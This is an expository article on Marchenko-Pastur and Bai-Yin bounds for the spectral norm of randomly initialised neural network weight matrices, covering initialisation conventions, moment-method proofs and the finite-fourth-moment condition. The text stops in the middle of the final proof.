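# Marchenko-Pastur bounds on the spectral norm of random weight matrices in wide neural networks

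## What does it mean for a random weight matrix to stay bounded as a network widens?

A Marchenko-Pastur bound is an upper bound on how far the random initial weights of a wide neural network layer can stretch a vector. These weights form a matrix, which is a table of numbers. As the matrix grows, its greatest possible stretch, divided by the square root of its side length, approaches a fixed number, which is 2 for a square matrix whose entries have variance 1. Researchers use that number to prove that very wide networks train predictably, to choose initial weights and learning rates, and to work out when deep networks stay stable. The bound is named after the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes how the stretch of a large random matrix is spread over its different directions, but proving the bound also requires the Bai-Yin theorem.

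### A layer and its matrix

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a vector x of n numbers, by an m × n matrix W and applies a fixed function φ to each of the m results, so its output is h = φ(Wx). Each row of W holds the weights that one unit gives to the n inputs. The most familiar choice of φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Most layers also add a constant, the bias, to each unit's sum, but biases don't affect how W changes the lengths of vectors.

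The width of a network is the number of units in a hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output. An n×n weight matrix connects two neighbouring hidden layers of width n, so at width 4,096 it has almost 17 million entries. Software normally draws each entry independently from a distribution with mean zero. Gradient descent then changes the entries in many small steps to reduce the network's error.

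The length ‖x‖ of a vector x is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The vectors of length 1 form a sphere, which a square matrix W turns into an ellipsoid. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values of W, and the largest of them is the spectral norm, written ‖W‖. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1, so its spectral norm is 3. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (Vershynin, 2010) gives an equivalent definition that also covers rectangular matrices, in which ‖W‖ is the smallest number M such that ‖Wx‖ ≤ M‖x‖ for every vector x.

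The Frobenius norm measures a matrix's size without regard to direction. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. For the small matrix above, both formulas give √10, about 3.16, while the spectral norm is 3. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and in a large random matrix it is far smaller.

### Why the entries have to shrink

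Suppose W is an n×n matrix whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of its n² entries average about 1, so its Frobenius norm is about n.

Let x be a vector of length 1 chosen independently of W. Each coordinate of Wx is a sum of the terms Wᵢⱼxⱼ. Because the entries of W are independent, the variances add, and the coordinate has variance x₁² + … + xₙ² = 1. Wx has n coordinates, so its squared length is about n and its length is about √n.

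The spectral norm is harder to estimate because it involves every direction at once. By the Bai-Yin theorem, as Vershynin states it for normally distributed entries, ‖W‖/(2√n) converges to 1 with probability one as n grows. At width 1,024, the Frobenius norm is near 1,024, a fixed vector grows by a factor near 32, and no vector grows by a factor of much more than 64. At width 4,096, the three figures are 4,096, 64 and 128.

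The squares of the n singular values add up to about n², so their average is about n and the root-mean-square singular value is about √n. The largest singular value is only about twice that because the entries are independent. A matrix with every entry equal to 1 has a Frobenius norm of exactly n, and its spectral norm is also n, because it stretches the vector with equal coordinates by a factor of n and sends every perpendicular vector to zero. Replacing the ones with independent random signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability, leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged, but at width 4,096 it reduces the spectral norm from 4,096 to about 128.

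A stretch of order √n is still too large for a network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, point out that if each layer multiplies a signal by β, then L layers multiply it by β to the power L. With β = 32, ten layers (ignoring φ) give a factor of about 10¹⁵. The remedy is to set the standard deviation of the entries proportional to 1/√n, or to divide the entries by √n after drawing them. The normalised spectral norm then levels off as n grows. This norm is ‖W‖/√n if the entries have variance 1, or ‖W‖ itself if they have variance 1/n. A random weight matrix "stays bounded" if one constant caps its normalised spectral norm at every large width.

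A fixed standard deviation cannot keep the spectral norm bounded as width grows. The general-purpose normal initialiser in Keras' *Layer weight initializers* defaults to a standard deviation of 0.05. For a square layer, this gives a spectral norm near 2 at width 400, which is harmless, and near 10 at width 10,000. Too small a standard deviation can instead make gradients shrink as they travel back through the network. He et al. calculated that, in a model with ten convolutional layers and a standard deviation of 0.01 throughout, gradients travelling from the tenth convolutional layer back to the second would be about 17,000 times smaller than under their own width-dependent rule.

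### Converting between conventions

Papers and software packages scale the weights differently, so a constant from one source is easily misread in another. Multiplying every entry by c multiplies every singular value by c, which makes it simple to convert between scalings. If the entries of a square n × n layer have standard deviation σ, the layer stretches a fixed vector by about σ√n and has a spectral norm of about 2σ√n. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2010) states the theorem for any distribution with mean zero, unit variance and a finite fourth moment (a condition on how rare very large entries are), so the limit is the same, for example, for normal and uniform entries of equal variance.

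Much of the theory uses the NTK (neural tangent kernel) parametrisation, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. The trainable entries have variance 1 and are multiplied by a separate factor of 1/√n, as in the layer formula in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020). The standard parametrisation puts the factor inside, so the trainable entries have variance 1/n. At the start of training the two are the same random network, with the same singular values. They then train differently, because moving the factor outside divides the gradient for each trainable entry by √n and divides the effect of each step by √n again. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) therefore describes the NTK parametrisation as equivalent to a learning rate in each layer inversely proportional to width. The *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large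 & Infinite Width* (2023) also state that the two parametrisations have the same infinite-width limit at initialisation but behave differently under gradient descent.

He initialisation, designed for ReLU layers, uses variance 2/n. Its derivation tracks the signal's mean square. A sum distributed symmetrically around zero loses half of its mean square when the ReLU removes the negative values, so He and colleagues doubled the variance to compensate. They compared the result with the older "Xavier" or Glorot rule, which amounts to variance 1/n in the form they tested. In a 14-layer model the choice hardly mattered, with a top-1 error on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark of 33.82% under their rule and 33.90% under the older one. In a 30-layer model, the network with variance 2/n learned, while the one with variance 1/n stalled completely.

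Software defaults differ too. Keras' *Dense* layer uses the Glorot uniform rule, which has variance 2/(m+n), or 1/n when the layer is square. Flax, a neural-network library built on JAX, defaults to JAX's LeCun normal rule, which has variance 1/n for a layer with n inputs. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *Linear* layer draws weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. A uniform distribution on [−b, b] has variance b²/3, so these weights have variance 1/(3n).

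For a square layer, the conventions convert as follows.

| Convention | Variance of the entries | Stretch of a fixed vector | Limit of the spectral norm | Default dense layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK parametrisation | 1, with 1/√n outside | 1 | 2 (including the outside factor) | none of the three |
| LeCun; Glorot if square | 1/n | 1 | 2 | Flax, Keras |
| He | 2/n | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 | none of the three |
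| Uniform on ±1/√n | 1/(3n) | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 | 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 | PyTorch |

The PyTorch row is the most likely to confuse readers. PyTorch draws its default weights with `kaiming_uniform_`, a routine named after Kaiming He, but their variance is a sixth of that in He initialisation. The difference comes from the setting a = √5, which PyTorch passes to the routine. Under the formulas in PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019), this setting makes the gain √(2/(1+5)) = 1/√3 and the end points of the draw ±1/√n.

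By He's calculation, the mean square of the signal in a deep ReLU network with these defaults falls by a factor of six at every layer. After ten layers, ignoring biases, the signal's length has shrunk by a factor of nearly 7,800, even though the spectral norm of each matrix is slightly above 1. A bound on ‖W‖ rules out explosion within a layer, but the signal can still vanish over many layers.

### Layers that are not square

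For a matrix with m outputs and n inputs, the aspect ratio is γ = m/n. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, use the standard approximation for normal entries with standard deviation σ: the spectral norm is about σ(√n + √m), while a fixed vector is stretched by about σ√m. With variance 1/n these become 1 + √γ and √γ. A square layer gives back the familiar 2 and 1. A layer with four times as many outputs as inputs has a spectral norm near 3, and one with a quarter as many has a norm near 1.5. (Rudelson and Vershynin divide by the square root of the longer side instead, so their constant looks different for the same matrix.)

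The limit is a constant only if γ converges as the network widens. γ converges for weight matrices between hidden layers whose widths grow in proportion, but usually not for the first and last weight matrices, because the data fix the input size and the task fixes the output size.

If a first layer has 100 inputs and weights of variance 1/100, its spectral norm is about 11 with 10,000 hidden units and about 101 with a million. Most of this growth occurs because the output vector has more coordinates, while the typical size of each coordinate stays the same. Still, a proof that uses a bound of 2 on this layer's norm is wrong. The Glorot rule sets the variance to 2/(m+n), which gives a limit of √2(√m + √n)/√(m+n), and this never exceeds 2 for any shape of matrix. But when the input size of a first layer is fixed and the number of units grows, the Glorot rule makes each unit's signal shrink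 toward zero.

The last layer shows the opposite pattern. With 10 outputs, 1,000 inputs and variance 1/1,000, it shrinks a fixed vector to about a tenth of its length, but its spectral norm is about 1.1. The layer therefore scales some input direction by about eleven times as much as a typical one. This ratio is 1 + √(n/m), which is at most 2 when m is at least n.

### The typical stretch and the worst case

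The estimate of √n for a fixed vector x assumed that x was chosen independently of W. A vector chosen using W can be stretched more. If W is square with unit-variance entries and x is its first row scaled to length 1, the first output is the length of that row, about √n, rather than a number of order 1. The other n − 1 rows are still independent of x and together add about n to the squared length of the output. The total squared length is then about 2n, so W stretches x by about 1.41√n. Even the best x, which depends on every row, is stretched by only about 2√n.

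Proofs about neural networks need this worst case because the vectors that W multiplies usually depend on W. Gradients have been backpropagated through the weights, an adversary can choose a perturbation based on them, and trained features have adapted to them. The inequality ‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖W‖‖x‖ holds for every x, even one that depends on W, so a bound on ‖W‖ covers all of these cases.

The largest singular value of a weight matrix can determine whether a model is well defined. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (Aarts, Lucini and Park, 2024) studies a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that represents a probability distribution over M visible units by linking them through W to at most M hidden ones. The distribution is well defined only if μ² − σₕ²s² is positive for every singular value s of W, where 1/μ² and σₕ² are variances assigned to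 the visible and hidden units. If the entries of W have variance 1/M, the largest s² is about 4 when the two layers are equal in size, and smaller otherwise. The paper therefore requires μ² > 4σₕ². The average s² in the square case is only 1, but if μ² were set just above σₕ² on that basis, the supposed probability density would grow without limit in some directions.

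## What does the Marchenko-Pastur law say about a weight matrix?

The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the distribution of all the singular values when the matrix is large, and the constant 1 + √γ is the upper end of that distribution.

The law describes the eigenvalues of the m × m matrix S = WWᵀ/n, where the entries of W are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. An eigenvalue of S is a factor by which S rescales some vector without turning it. These eigenvalues are the squares of W's normalised singular values, with extra zeros if m is larger than n. The law uses the squares because they are easier to work with than the singular values themselves.

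### The density and its edges

Fleermann and Kirsch (2022), in *Proof Methods in Random Matrix Theory*, give the law in the following form. Let m and n grow together so that m/n tends to a positive number γ. Then, with probability one, the share of S's eigenvalues in any fixed interval tends to the share that the Marchenko-Pastur distribution gives it. That distribution has the density

f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx) for x between a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)²,

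and density zero elsewhere. If γ is greater than 1, the area under this curve is only 1/γ, and the remaining share of 1 − 1/γ sits at exactly zero. The reason is that an m × n matrix has rank at most n, so at least m − n of the m eigenvalues of S must vanish.

The formula is simplest for a square matrix, where a = 0 and b = 4. In terms of the normalised singular value s = √x, the density becomes √(4 − s²)/π for s between 0 and 2, which is a quarter circle with its height rescaled. According to lecture notes from EPFL, people sometimes call the γ = 1 law for eigenvalues the "quarter circle law", although the eigenvalue density doesn't have that shape.

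A network starts from one draw of its weights, so it matters that the law holds for single large matrices and not only on average over many. Meckes (2020) explains in *The Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* that, because the convergence holds with probability one, a histogram from one large simulated matrix is likely to resemble the limiting curve.

### From data tables to weight matrices

Marchenko and Pastur published the law in 1967, in work on sample covariance matrices. Suppose an m × n matrix X holds measurements of m variables on each of n subjects. If the variables have mean 0, XXᵀ/n estimates their covariance matrix. If they are also uncorrelated with variance 1, the true covariance matrix is the identity, and all its eigenvalues equal 1.

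If the number of variables stays fixed while the number of subjects grows, the sample covariance matrix converges to the identity. Marchenko and Pastur let both numbers grow in proportion and found that the eigenvalues then do not gather around 1 (Heiny and Mikosch, 2020, *Almost sure convergence of the largest and smallest eigenvalues...*). Even with four times as many subjects as variables, the eigenvalues spread from 0.25 to 2.25.

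In a weight matrix, the output units correspond to the variables and the inputs to the subjects. Entry (i, j) of S is the product of the weights of units i and j on the same input, averaged over the n inputs. The diagonal entries are close to 1. Each off-diagonal entry has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, or about 0.03 for 1,024 inputs.

These off-diagonal entries are tiny, but there are about m² of them, and their squares add up to about m²/n. Dividing by m, the number of eigenvalues, gives an average squared distance from 1 of about m/n = γ. The m weight vectors in a wide layer are therefore far from a perpendicular set, even though any two of them are nearly perpendicular.

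A freshly initialised weight matrix meets the law's assumptions because its entries are independent, with mean zero and a common variance. *A note on the asymptotics of random density matrices* (2017) states the law for any independent, identically distributed entries with mean 0 and variance 1, and notes that this is more general than the original theorem. Normal weights, uniform weights and random signs with the same variance therefore all give the same curve.

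### Two layers worked through

The table compares a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, one with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and one with 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs.

| Outputs × inputs | γ | Range of non-zero eigenvalues of S | Range of normalised singular values | Range of singular values at entry variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 64 |
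| 4,096 × 1,024 | 4 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 32 to 96 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 1/4 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 32 to 96 |

The bottom two rows agree in the last column because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values. Their normalised values differ because one layer divides by √1,024 = 32 and the other by √4,096 = 64.

For the square layer, the quarter-circle density puts about 61% of the normalised singular values below 1. About 6.4% (roughly 65 of the 1,024) are below 0.1, so the layer almost erases a small part of its input. About 1.3% (roughly 14) are above 1.9.

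For the 4,096 × 1,024 layer, 3,072 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of S are zero, because 1,024 inputs can span at most 1,024 dimensions of the output space. The other 1,024 eigenvalues correspond to normalised singular values that, apart from a vanishing share, lie between 1 and 3, so the layer loses hardly any of the input.

### The derivation by counting paths

The k-th moment of the eigenvalues is the average of their k-th powers. It equals (1/m) tr Sᵏ, where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Fleermann and Kirsch prove the law by computing the limit of every moment. Multiplying out the matrices gives

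(1/m) tr Sᵏ = (1/(m·nᵏ)) Σ W(i₁,j₁) W(i₂,j₁) W(i₂,j₂) W(i₃,j₂) ⋯ W(iₖ,jₖ) W(i₁,jₖ),

where every i runs over the m outputs and every j over the n inputs. Each product traces a closed path through the layer. The path starts at output unit i₁, crosses a connection to input j₁, crosses another to output i₂, and returns to i₁ after 2k steps.

The expected value of a product is zero if its path crosses some connection exactly once, because that weight has mean zero and is independent of everything else in the product. A path whose product has a nonzero expected value therefore crosses each of its connections at least twice. Such a path has 2k steps, so it uses at most k different connections, and k connections can join at most k + 1 units.

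Since m and n are of the same order, the number of paths through v different units is of order nᵛ, while the factor in front of the sum is of order 1/nᵏ⁺¹. Paths through k or fewer units therefore contribute a total of order 1/n if the weights have bounded moments. Only paths with exactly k + 1 units and k connections contribute in the limit. Their connections form a tree, a network without loops, and the path crosses each connection once in each direction. The product then consists of k squared weights, whose expected value is 1.

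For k = 1, each path goes from an output to an input and back. There are mn such paths, and the factor in front is 1/(mn), so the first moment is 1.

For k = 2 the path is i₁, j₁, i₂, j₂, i₁, and there are two possible trees:

- If i₁ = i₂ and j₁ ≠ j₂, one output joins two inputs. There are mn(n − 1) such paths, and division by mn² gives a limit of 1.
- If j₁ = j₂ and i₁ ≠ i₂, one input joins two outputs. There are m(m − 1)n such paths, and division by mn² gives a limit of γ.

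If both pairs coincide, the path crosses one connection four times. The mn such paths together contribute the fourth moment of an entry divided by n, which disappears in the limit. The second moment is therefore 1 + γ. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of γ, which matches the estimate from the off-diagonal entries.

For general k, a tree with r + 1 outputs and k − r inputs allows about mʳ⁺¹nᵏ⁻ʳ choices of units. After division by m·nᵏ this tends to γʳ. It remains to count the different routes. Writing C(k,r) for the number of ways to choose r things from k, the count is the Narayana number

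N(k,r) = C(k,r) · C(k−1,r) / (r + 1).

Fleermann and Kirsch obtain N(k,r) by recording a +1 whenever the path reaches a new output and a −1 whenever it leaves an output for the last time. A path with r + 1 outputs has r marks of each sign, each with k − 1 possible places, and the running total can never fall below zero. Without that last condition, there are C(k−1,r)² arrangements. A reflection argument shows that C(k−1,r+1) · C(k−1,r−1) of them violate it, and the difference is N(k,r). For k = 3 and r = 1, 1 of the 4 arrangements is invalid, so N(3,1) = 3.

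The k-th moment of the limiting law is then the sum of N(k,r)γʳ over r from 0 to k − 1. The first four moments are

1, 1 + γ, 1 + 3γ + γ², and 1 + 6γ + 6γ² + γ³.

For a square matrix, the first four moments of the Marchenko-Pastur distribution are 1, 2, 5 and 14, which are the Catalan numbers C(2k,k)/(k + 1). *Universality results for largest eigenvalues of some sample covariance matrix ensembles* (2007) credits Jonsson with proving the link between Narayana numbers and the moments of the distribution.

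So far the calculation concerns expected values. Fleermann and Kirsch count pairs of paths that share a connection to show that the variance of each moment shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², which is fast enough for the moments of a single growing matrix to converge with probability one. Only one distribution on a bounded interval can have a given list of moments, and f (with its lump at zero, if any) has these limits as its moments, so the law follows.

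Another proof replaces powers of the eigenvalues with the function 1/(λ − z), where z is a complex number off the real line. Its average over the eigenvalues λ is the Stieltjes transform, g(z). Speicher (2023), in *High-Dimensional Analysis*, removes one column of a matrix with normal entries and compares the transforms before and after. In the limit this yields the quadratic equation

γz·g² − (1 − z − γ)·g + 1 = 0.

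Its solution contains the square root of (z − a)(z − b). For real z, this root is imaginary only between a and b, where the density is the imaginary part of g divided by π. The edges of the density are a and b because the expression under the root changes sign at those points.

### How the moments locate the edge

High powers magnify large eigenvalues, so the high moments should reveal where the distribution ends. With the substitution x = 1 + γ + 2√γ·t, *Deformation of Marchenko-Pastur distribution for the correlated time series* (2023) writes the k-th moment as

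(2/π) ∫ (1 + γ + 2√γ·t)ᵏ⁻¹ √(1 − t²) dt, with t running from −1 to 1.

The bracket never exceeds b = (1 + √γ)², and the factor (2/π)√(1 − t²) integrates to 1, so the k-th moment is at most bᵏ⁻¹. For a lower bound, we can restrict the integral to t > 1 − δ, for some small δ > 0. The bracket is at least b − 2√γ·δ there, so the moment is at least c·(b − 2√γ·δ)ᵏ⁻¹, where c > 0 does not depend on k.

As k grows, the k-th root of c tends to 1, so in the limit the k-th root of the moment lies between b − 2√γ·δ and b. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the limit is b, the bulk edge.

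For a square matrix, the k-th root of the k-th Catalan number converges slowly to the edge, which is 4. It is about 2.65 at k = 10, 3.71 at k = 100 and 3.96 at k = 1,000.

### Why finite variance is enough

The path count used bounded moments of every order, but *Resolvent convergence under heterogeneous second-moment profiles and quadratic-form control* (2021) proves the law for independent, identically distributed entries with mean 0 and variance 1, without any condition on higher moments. The distribution may change with the size of the matrix, as long as the share of the variance that comes from increasingly rare and large entries goes to zero as the matrix grows.

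A cut-off argument explains why. It splits W into W′ + R, where W′ keeps the entries whose absolute value is below a large threshold and R holds the rest, with both parts shifted to have mean zero. Because the variance is finite, a high enough threshold makes the variance ε of R's entries arbitrarily small. The path count applies to W′ after a slight rescaling to restore variance 1, because the entries of W′ are bounded.

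The remaining step is to show that R hardly changes the histogram. Fleermann and Kirsch quote the Hoffman-Wielandt inequality, which limits how far the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix can move when the matrix changes. Its version for singular values bounds the sum of the squared movements by the squared Frobenius norm of R, which is about εmn. After normalisation, the average squared movement is at most about ε.

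This argument bounds an average over the m singular values. If all the permitted movement fell on one of them, that value would move by √(εm), which grows without limit as the layer widens, but the histogram would still converge to the same curve.

### Why the law gives no upper bound

The law does give a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue. Any interval just below b has positive probability p under f, so about pm of a large matrix's m eigenvalues lie there. Heiny and Mikosch therefore infer from the law that, with probability one, the largest eigenvalue of S is at least (1 + √γ)², up to an error that vanishes as n grows.

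The law gives no similar upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. It implies that the fraction of eigenvalues above b tends to zero, but some eigenvalues could still lie there. There could be one, or ten, or √m of them, since √m/m also tends to zero. Meckes makes the same point about the semicircle law, the counterpart of the Marchenko-Pastur law for symmetric random matrices. Such matrices could often have very large eigenvalues without contradicting the semicircle law, as long as there were few enough of them.

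A rank-one example proves this. Let u and v be unit vectors chosen independently of W, with m and n coordinates respectively, and let A = W + n·uvᵀ. The added matrix n·uvᵀ maps v to n·u and every vector perpendicular to v to zero.

To see that A obeys the same law, fix a threshold t. The number of singular values of W above t is the largest dimension of a subspace in which W stretches every non-zero vector by a factor of more than t. Keeping only the vectors in that subspace that are perpendicular to v removes at most one dimension, and A and W act identically on the vectors that remain. A therefore has at most one fewer singular value above t than W. Swapping A and W shows that it also has at most one more. The share of eigenvalues above any level therefore changes by at most 1/m, so the limiting histogram stays the same.

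The norm becomes much larger. For unit vectors u and v, ‖A‖ is at least uᵀAv = n + uᵀWv, and the random term uᵀWv has mean 0 and variance 1. The normalised spectral norm is therefore at least about n/√n = √n. In a square layer it is about 32 at width 1,024 and about 64 at width 4,096, although the law's upper edge for normalised singular values stays at 2.

In a square layer, if every coordinate of u and v equals 1/√n, then n·uvᵀ adds 1 to every weight. This shift in the mean of the weights is enough to violate the bound. If u and v each have a single non-zero coordinate, n·uvᵀ changes only one weight but has about the same effect on the norm.

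The change does affect the moments. The average eigenvalue of AAᵀ/n tends to 1 + 1/γ, which is 2 for a square matrix, while the mean of the limiting law is still 1. Fleermann and Kirsch give a simpler example, a distribution with a share 1/n of its mass at eⁿ and the rest at zero. As n grows, the distribution converges to a point mass at zero, while every moment goes to infinity. Showing that the moments converge to those of the limiting law is therefore one way to prove the law, but the law can hold even when they don't.

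A rank-one change can also be too weak to move the largest eigenvalue. Speicher considers normal data whose variance is 1 + μ in one direction and 1 in all others. This is equivalent to multiplying the output of W along one direction by √(1 + μ). For a square matrix, the largest eigenvalue of S stays at the edge of 4 if μ is at most 1. For larger μ, it moves to 2 + μ + 1/μ. Doubling the output in one direction (μ = 3) therefore raises the largest normalised singular value from 2 to about 2.31 but does not change the limiting histogram.

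The moments used to derive the law don't give a useful upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of S, even when W is left unchanged. That eigenvalue is at most the k-th root of tr Sᵏ, which is m^(1/k) times the k-th root of the k-th moment. Because the derivation holds k fixed while m grows, the factor m^(1/k) grows without limit. Letting k increase with m would control this factor, but would require a much finer count of the paths that the derivation could discard.

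The same problem can arise in matrices that no one has altered by hand. Heiny and Mikosch describe matrices with independent entries that have mean zero and finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. The Marchenko-Pastur law holds for these matrices, but with probability one, the largest eigenvalue of S exceeds every fixed bound infinitely often as the matrix grows. The Bai-Yin theorem excludes such cases by requiring a finite fourth moment.

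## Why does bounding the largest singular value take a finite fourth moment?

An n×n weight matrix has n² entries, and if they have variance 1, its spectral norm is normally about 2√n. A single entry much larger than √n in absolute value can push the norm well above that, because the spectral norm is at least as large as the absolute value of every entry. This follows because the matrix maps the j-th coordinate vector, which has length 1, to its j-th column, and the length of a column is at least the absolute value of any entry in it.

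The bound holds only if the largest of the N = n² independent entries stays small compared with √n, which equals N^(1/4). The fourth moment of an entry w, written E[w⁴], is the average of its fourth power, and it is finite only if very large entries are rare enough. Normal and uniform initial weights meet this condition because all their moments are finite.

### From Geman to Bai and Yin

Geman (1980) proved in *A Limit Theorem for the Norm of Random Matrices* that the normalised spectral norm converges if the entries are independent with mean zero and their k-th absolute moment is at most k^(αk), for some constant α and every k ≥ 2. Normal and uniform entries satisfy this condition. It excludes all distributions with power-law tails because their high moments are infinite. For example, it excludes Student's t with ten degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal but has an infinite tenth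 moment.

Later work needed fewer moments. Bai, Silverstein and Yin (1988), in *A Note on the Largest Eigenvalue of a Large Dimensional Sample Covariance...*, credit a 1984 report by Silverstein with showing that slightly more than six finite moments give convergence with probability one, and slightly more than four give the weaker convergence in probability. Yin, Bai and Krishnaiah (1988), in *On the limit of the largest eigenvalue of the large dimensional sample...*, then reduced the requirement to exactly four.

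*Limit of the Smallest Eigenvalue of a Large Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrix* (Bai and Yin, 1993) derives the limit of the smallest eigenvalue under the same finite-fourth-moment condition. Its method also gives a new proof of the limit of the largest eigenvalue, which is why "Bai-Yin theorem" usually refers to both limits.

### The exact statement

Let wᵢⱼ, for i, j = 1, 2, 3, …, be independent random variables with the same distribution, mean 0, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment. They fill a table that continues forever to the right and downwards. For each n, let Wₙ be the top-left corner of this table with m rows and n columns, where m/n tends to a positive number γ as n grows. In the form that Bai and Silverstein give in *Exact Separation of Eigenvalues of Large Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices*, two limits then hold with probability one:

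- The largest eigenvalue of S = WₙWₙᵀ/n tends to (1 + √γ)², so ‖Wₙ‖/√n tends to 1 + √γ.
- The min(m, n)-th largest eigenvalue of S tends to (1 − √γ)², so the smallest normalised singular value tends to |1 − √γ|.

"With probability one", or "almost surely", refers to a single draw of the whole infinite table, which fixes the norm at every width. The resulting sequence of normalised norms converges for all tables outside a set of probability zero. For each table where it converges, and for any tolerance, such as 0.01, the normalised norm stays within that tolerance of its limit past some width. That width differs from table to table, and the theorem gives no estimate of it.

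Convergence in probability is weaker. It means that the probability of a deviation of more than 0.01 goes to zero as the width grows, but a single table may still have such deviations at infinitely many widths.

The shared table matters because neighbouring matrices have most of their entries in common. A 1,001 × 1,001 corner adds only 2,001 entries to the 1,000 × 1,000 corner inside it, which gives few new chances of a very large entry. Someone comparing networks of different widths would normally draw each matrix afresh, which means about a million new entries at width 1,001.

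If the matrix is drawn afresh at each width, almost-sure convergence requires a finite sixth moment. At width n, the expected number of entries with |w| > c√n is n²·P(|w| > c√n), and the sum of this quantity over n is finite exactly when E[w⁶] is finite. Silverstein requires slightly more than six moments, just above this threshold. For bounded entries, such as uniform weights, Bai and Silverstein note that the theorem holds however the matrices of different widths are related.

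### Why a finite fourth moment is enough

The Marchenko-Pastur law already implies that the largest eigenvalue of S cannot converge to a value below the bulk edge b = (1 + √γ)². We still need to show that, for every z > b, the largest eigenvalue is eventually below z.

The proof starts by removing large entries. Fix a small δ > 0 and call an entry of Wₙ large if its absolute value exceeds δ√n. Group the widths into ranges from 2^(k−1) to 2^k. Every Wₙ in the k-th range lies inside the corner of width 2^k, which has about γ·4^k entries, and any large entry there exceeds δ·2^((k−1)/2). The expected number of such entries is at most about

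γ · 4^k · P(w⁴ > δ⁴ · 4^(k−1)).

For a given value of w, the sum over k includes only the powers 4^k smaller than 4w⁴/δ⁴, which add up to at most 16w⁴/(3δ⁴). Averaging over w and multiplying by γ gives a total of at most (16γ/3)·E[w⁴]/δ⁴, which is finite.

By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events occur. Because this sum is finite, a single table has, with probability one, some width beyond which Wₙ has no large entries. Beyond that width, a proof can set large entries to zero without changing the matrix. The same count still works if δ shrinks to zero slowly enough as n grows, which the last step of the proof requires.

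Setting large entries to zero can shift the mean of the distribution by at most E[w⁴]/(δ√n)³. For fixed δ, a matrix with this number in every position has a norm of order 1/√n, and dividing by √n makes it smaller still. The variance also falls slightly, but it tends to 1 as n grows, so both corrections vanish in the limit.

The last step again bounds the largest eigenvalue by the k-th root of tr Sᵏ, but now lets k grow with n to control the factor m^(1/k). For m = 1,024, that factor is about 2.7 at k = 7, 1.10 at k = 70 and 1.01 at k = 700. The factor tends to 1 whenever k grows faster than log n.

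Suppose the expected trace is at most m(b + ε)ᵏ for such a k, with ε small enough that b + ε < z. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the largest eigenvalue exceeds z is then at most

m · ((b + ε)/z)ᵏ.

When k grows faster than log n, this shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, so the sum of the probabilities over n is finite. The Borel-Cantelli lemma then implies that, with probability 1, the largest eigenvalue exceeds z at only finitely many widths.

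The bound on the expected trace comes from the same path count as the Marchenko-Pastur law, in which tree-shaped paths dominate. Now take a path that crosses one connection 2j times, with j at least 2, and every other connection twice. It visits j − 1 fewer units than a tree-shaped path of the same length, which costs a factor of 1/n^(j−1). The repeated connection contributes E[w^(2j)] in place of 1. Because no entry exceeds δ√n, this moment is at most

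(δ√n)^(2j−4) · E[w⁴] = δ^(2j−4) · n^(j−2) · E[w⁴].

Multiplying the two factors leaves δ^(2j−4)·E[w⁴]/n, so the repetition makes this type of path less important by a factor of order 1/n.

If only the variance were finite, the same estimate would use E[w²] and leave δ^(2j−2), without the factor 1/n. That is still small enough to prove the Marchenko-Pastur law, where k is fixed. But as k grows, the paths get longer and have more places to repeat a connection, and a small δ no longer outweighs their number. Even with four finite moments, most of the proof goes into showing that the number of path types grows too slowly to cancel the gain from the factor 1/n.

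The theorem also strengthens the cut-off argument for the Marchenko-Pastur law, in which W′ keeps only the entries of W below a fixed constant C. That argument limited only the average movement of the singular values. With a finite fourth moment, the theorem also applies to the removed part, W − W′, and so limits the movement of each singular value. In the limit, no normalised singular value moves by more than (1 + √γ) times the root-mean-square size of the part removed from each entry, a bound that Bai and Silverstein use. For example, cutting standard normal weights at ±4 moves no normalised singular value of a wide square layer by more than about 0.07.

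### Why an infinite fourth moment breaks the theorem

Bai and colleagues proved that the theorem fails whenever E[w⁴] is infinite. Their proof needs only the fact that a matrix's spectral norm is at least as large as the absolute value of every entry, which they write as a bound on the diagonal of S.

They divide the table into blocks that share no entries. Block k contains columns 2^(k−1) + 1 to 2^k, with as many rows as the matrix of width 2^k. It holds about γ·4^k/2 entries, all of which belong to that matrix. For a fixed number M, the expected number of entries in the block above M√n, with n = 2^k, is about

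(γ/2) · 4^k · P(w⁴ > M⁴ · 4^k).

The sum of these numbers over k is infinite. For any large value of w, the largest power 4^k below w⁴/M⁴ is at least a quarter of w⁴/M⁴, so the sum is at least a constant multiple of E[w⁴] minus a finite correction.

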